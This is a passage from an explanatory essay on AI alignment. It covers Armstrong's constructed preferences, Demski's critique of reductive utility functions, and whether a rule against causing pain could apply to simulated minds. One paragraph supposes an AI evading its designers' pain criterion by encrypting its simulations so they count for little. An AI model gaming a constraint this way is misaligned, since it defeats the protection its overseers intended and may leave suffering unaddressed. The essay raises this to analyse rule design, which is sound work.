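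Two equally good interpretations of the student's mental models could therefore give two utility functions. Armstrong can accept this more easily than Ku, because Armstrong thinks people construct the utility function rather than discover it. He hopes that any reasonable way of constructing it will avoid disasters. One commenter goes further and, like Ku's critic, treats preferences as part of a model of the person, so there are no "actual preferences" for an AI to check its answer against. On this view, indeterminacy gives the student a reason to want a say in how the AI models her, but it doesn't refute the programme.

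Armstrong's hope is plausible for the pill, because nothing terrible happens if the AI gets the weight on looking tough slightly wrong. It is less plausible when people's concepts stop working in unfamiliar situations. Physicists, for example, had to extend the concept of mass when they adopted special relativity. Episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022) covers Armstrong's later work on this problem, which he calls concept extrapolation.

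Another commenter on the programme wanted more positive conscious experiences to exist, but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained one, and so couldn't see how to extend the preference to every possible universe. Armstrong replied that the difficulty was connecting mental symbols to the world, and agreed that machine learning could not yet do this.

### Values without a list of possible worlds

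Abram Demski thinks that part of the problem comes from defining utility over complete physical worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he criticises a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a possible world is a full physical configuration of the universe, that a utility function gives each world a number, and that a computer could calculate that number as precisely as we like. If somebody cares about consciousness, her utility function must contain a consciousness-detector, because nothing in a list of particles marks which of them make up a mind.

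Demski's alternative draws on the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which assigns values directly to events. The student can value "I pass the exam" without first valuing every arrangement of particles in which she passes. The values only have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose passing in pain has a probability of 60% and a value of 0.9, while passing without pain has a probability of 20% and a value of 1. The student could then calculate the value of passing as (0.54 + 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.925 without any theory of physics.

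Demski also gives an example of a preference that reductive utility rules out. An agent gets 10 points if it ever pushes a button and loses 10 if it never does. A program that searches the agent's history for a push will search forever if there isn't one, so it can't calculate the utility of that history. But an agent that works with expectations only needs a probability that it will ever push the button, which it can revise as time passes.

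A reviewer of the post objects that these probabilities can be uncomputable too. Suppose a machine runs a randomly chosen program and pushes the button if the program ever stops. We can simulate what happens on any given day, but no program can calculate the probability that the machine will ever push the button. The reviewer also says that Demski hasn't explained what language the events are described in, or how an agent should revise the events' values as it learns, and that infra-Bayesian physicalism can handle changes in physics without giving up utility functions. Demski later acknowledged that he had combined several separate points, and that someone could believe in utilities for worlds without requiring them to be computable.

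He doubts that people have even an approximate utility function, but finds it easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, perhaps even at the level of neurons. This fits the evidence on value signals fairly well, since many of them seem to predict how good things will be given what the animal knows. But to read these expectations from the student's brain, we would still have to work out which proposition each one is about.

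*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a broader criticism by rejecting accounts that treat preferences as the basis of alignment, including the claims that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents should maximise expected utility. If that is right, designers don't need to derive a utility function from a decision algorithm.

### A rule against pain in any substrate

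All these approaches face a problem if designers want an AI never to cause pain in any substrate, meaning any material a mind might run on. The rule would cover people, animals and simulated minds. If the AI simulates the student's burn in full detail to predict her reaction, it breaks the rule only if the simulation feels pain.

Human ratings give the AI little help in recognising pain in a simulation. Raters recognise pain by signs such as cries, grimaces and complaints, but a computer simulating a burn may look just like one doing accounts. A rater who saw only the AI's accurate prediction would probably approve of it.

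Christiano's design would leave the question to the simulated person, who would have a long time to think about it. But if there is no fact about which computations a system performs, she will have to choose an answer rather than discover one, and somebody else might choose differently. Running the reflection in full to find out what to value would also be circular, because the AI might create somebody who suffers for centuries before it knew whether that was wrong. It would have to estimate her conclusions by rougher methods.

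Demski's approach lets the AI consider the proposition "this computer is in pain" without a formula that identifies pain at the level of particles. The AI still needs to know what would count as evidence for the proposition. It can use a person's reports and behaviour, but what counts as evidence about an unfamiliar program depends on a theory of which programs feel pain.

The theories disagree even about simple cases. This table assumes that, for the last two columns, the student's pain is a computation.

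| What the AI does | Only a system's physical make-up matters (Lerchner) | Causal structure matters (Chalmers) | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates a new burn in detail on an ordinary computer | No pain | Pain | Pain |
| Runs exactly the same simulation again | No pain | A second pain | No further pain |
| Stores a complete record of the first simulation | No pain | No further pain | No further pain |

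An AI could look for ways around whichever criterion its designers chose, so that it could still run its simulations. For example, some forms of encryption let a computer run a program without decrypting the data. An encrypted simulation of the burn would still respond to every change in its inputs as the original would, so it seems to meet Chalmers's conditions. Designers could instead give simpler interpretations more weight, as Tomasik suggests. If they counted only the length of the translating program, encryption would make little difference, because a short program could try every possible key. If they also counted how long the translation takes, the pain would get almost no weight in the AI's calculations. The AI would then have a reason to encrypt its simulations, even though encryption presumably wouldn't reduce any suffering in them.

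Designers could try to allow for their uncertainty by multiplying the number of possible pains by the probability that each is real. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a detailed simulation feels pain, and the AI plans to run a million of them. The expected number of pains is then 200,000. But if they also allow a 0.001% chance that a few lines of learning code feel pain, and computers run such code a trillion times, the expected number from the code is ten million. The AI would then give more weight to the code than to the simulated people, unless the designers decided that a pain in such simple code would be far less bad.

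A principled criterion may still be found. In an online debate with a sceptic, the researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out that it is hard to prove that no principled mapping from physics to computation exists. She thought that research on logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a program had a different output, might help. Questions of this kind also arise in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

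In the meantime, designers could use a narrower rule that doesn't mention pain, forbidding the AI to run detailed simulations of human or animal brains without permission, and have engineers inspect its programs. Engineers can disagree about how much detail is too much, but they could enforce a limit without settling which computations feel pain. The rule would protect a simulated copy of the student if such copies can suffer, and would prevent some useful research if they can't. It wouldn't protect a digital mind that could suffer but wasn't modelled on any brain.
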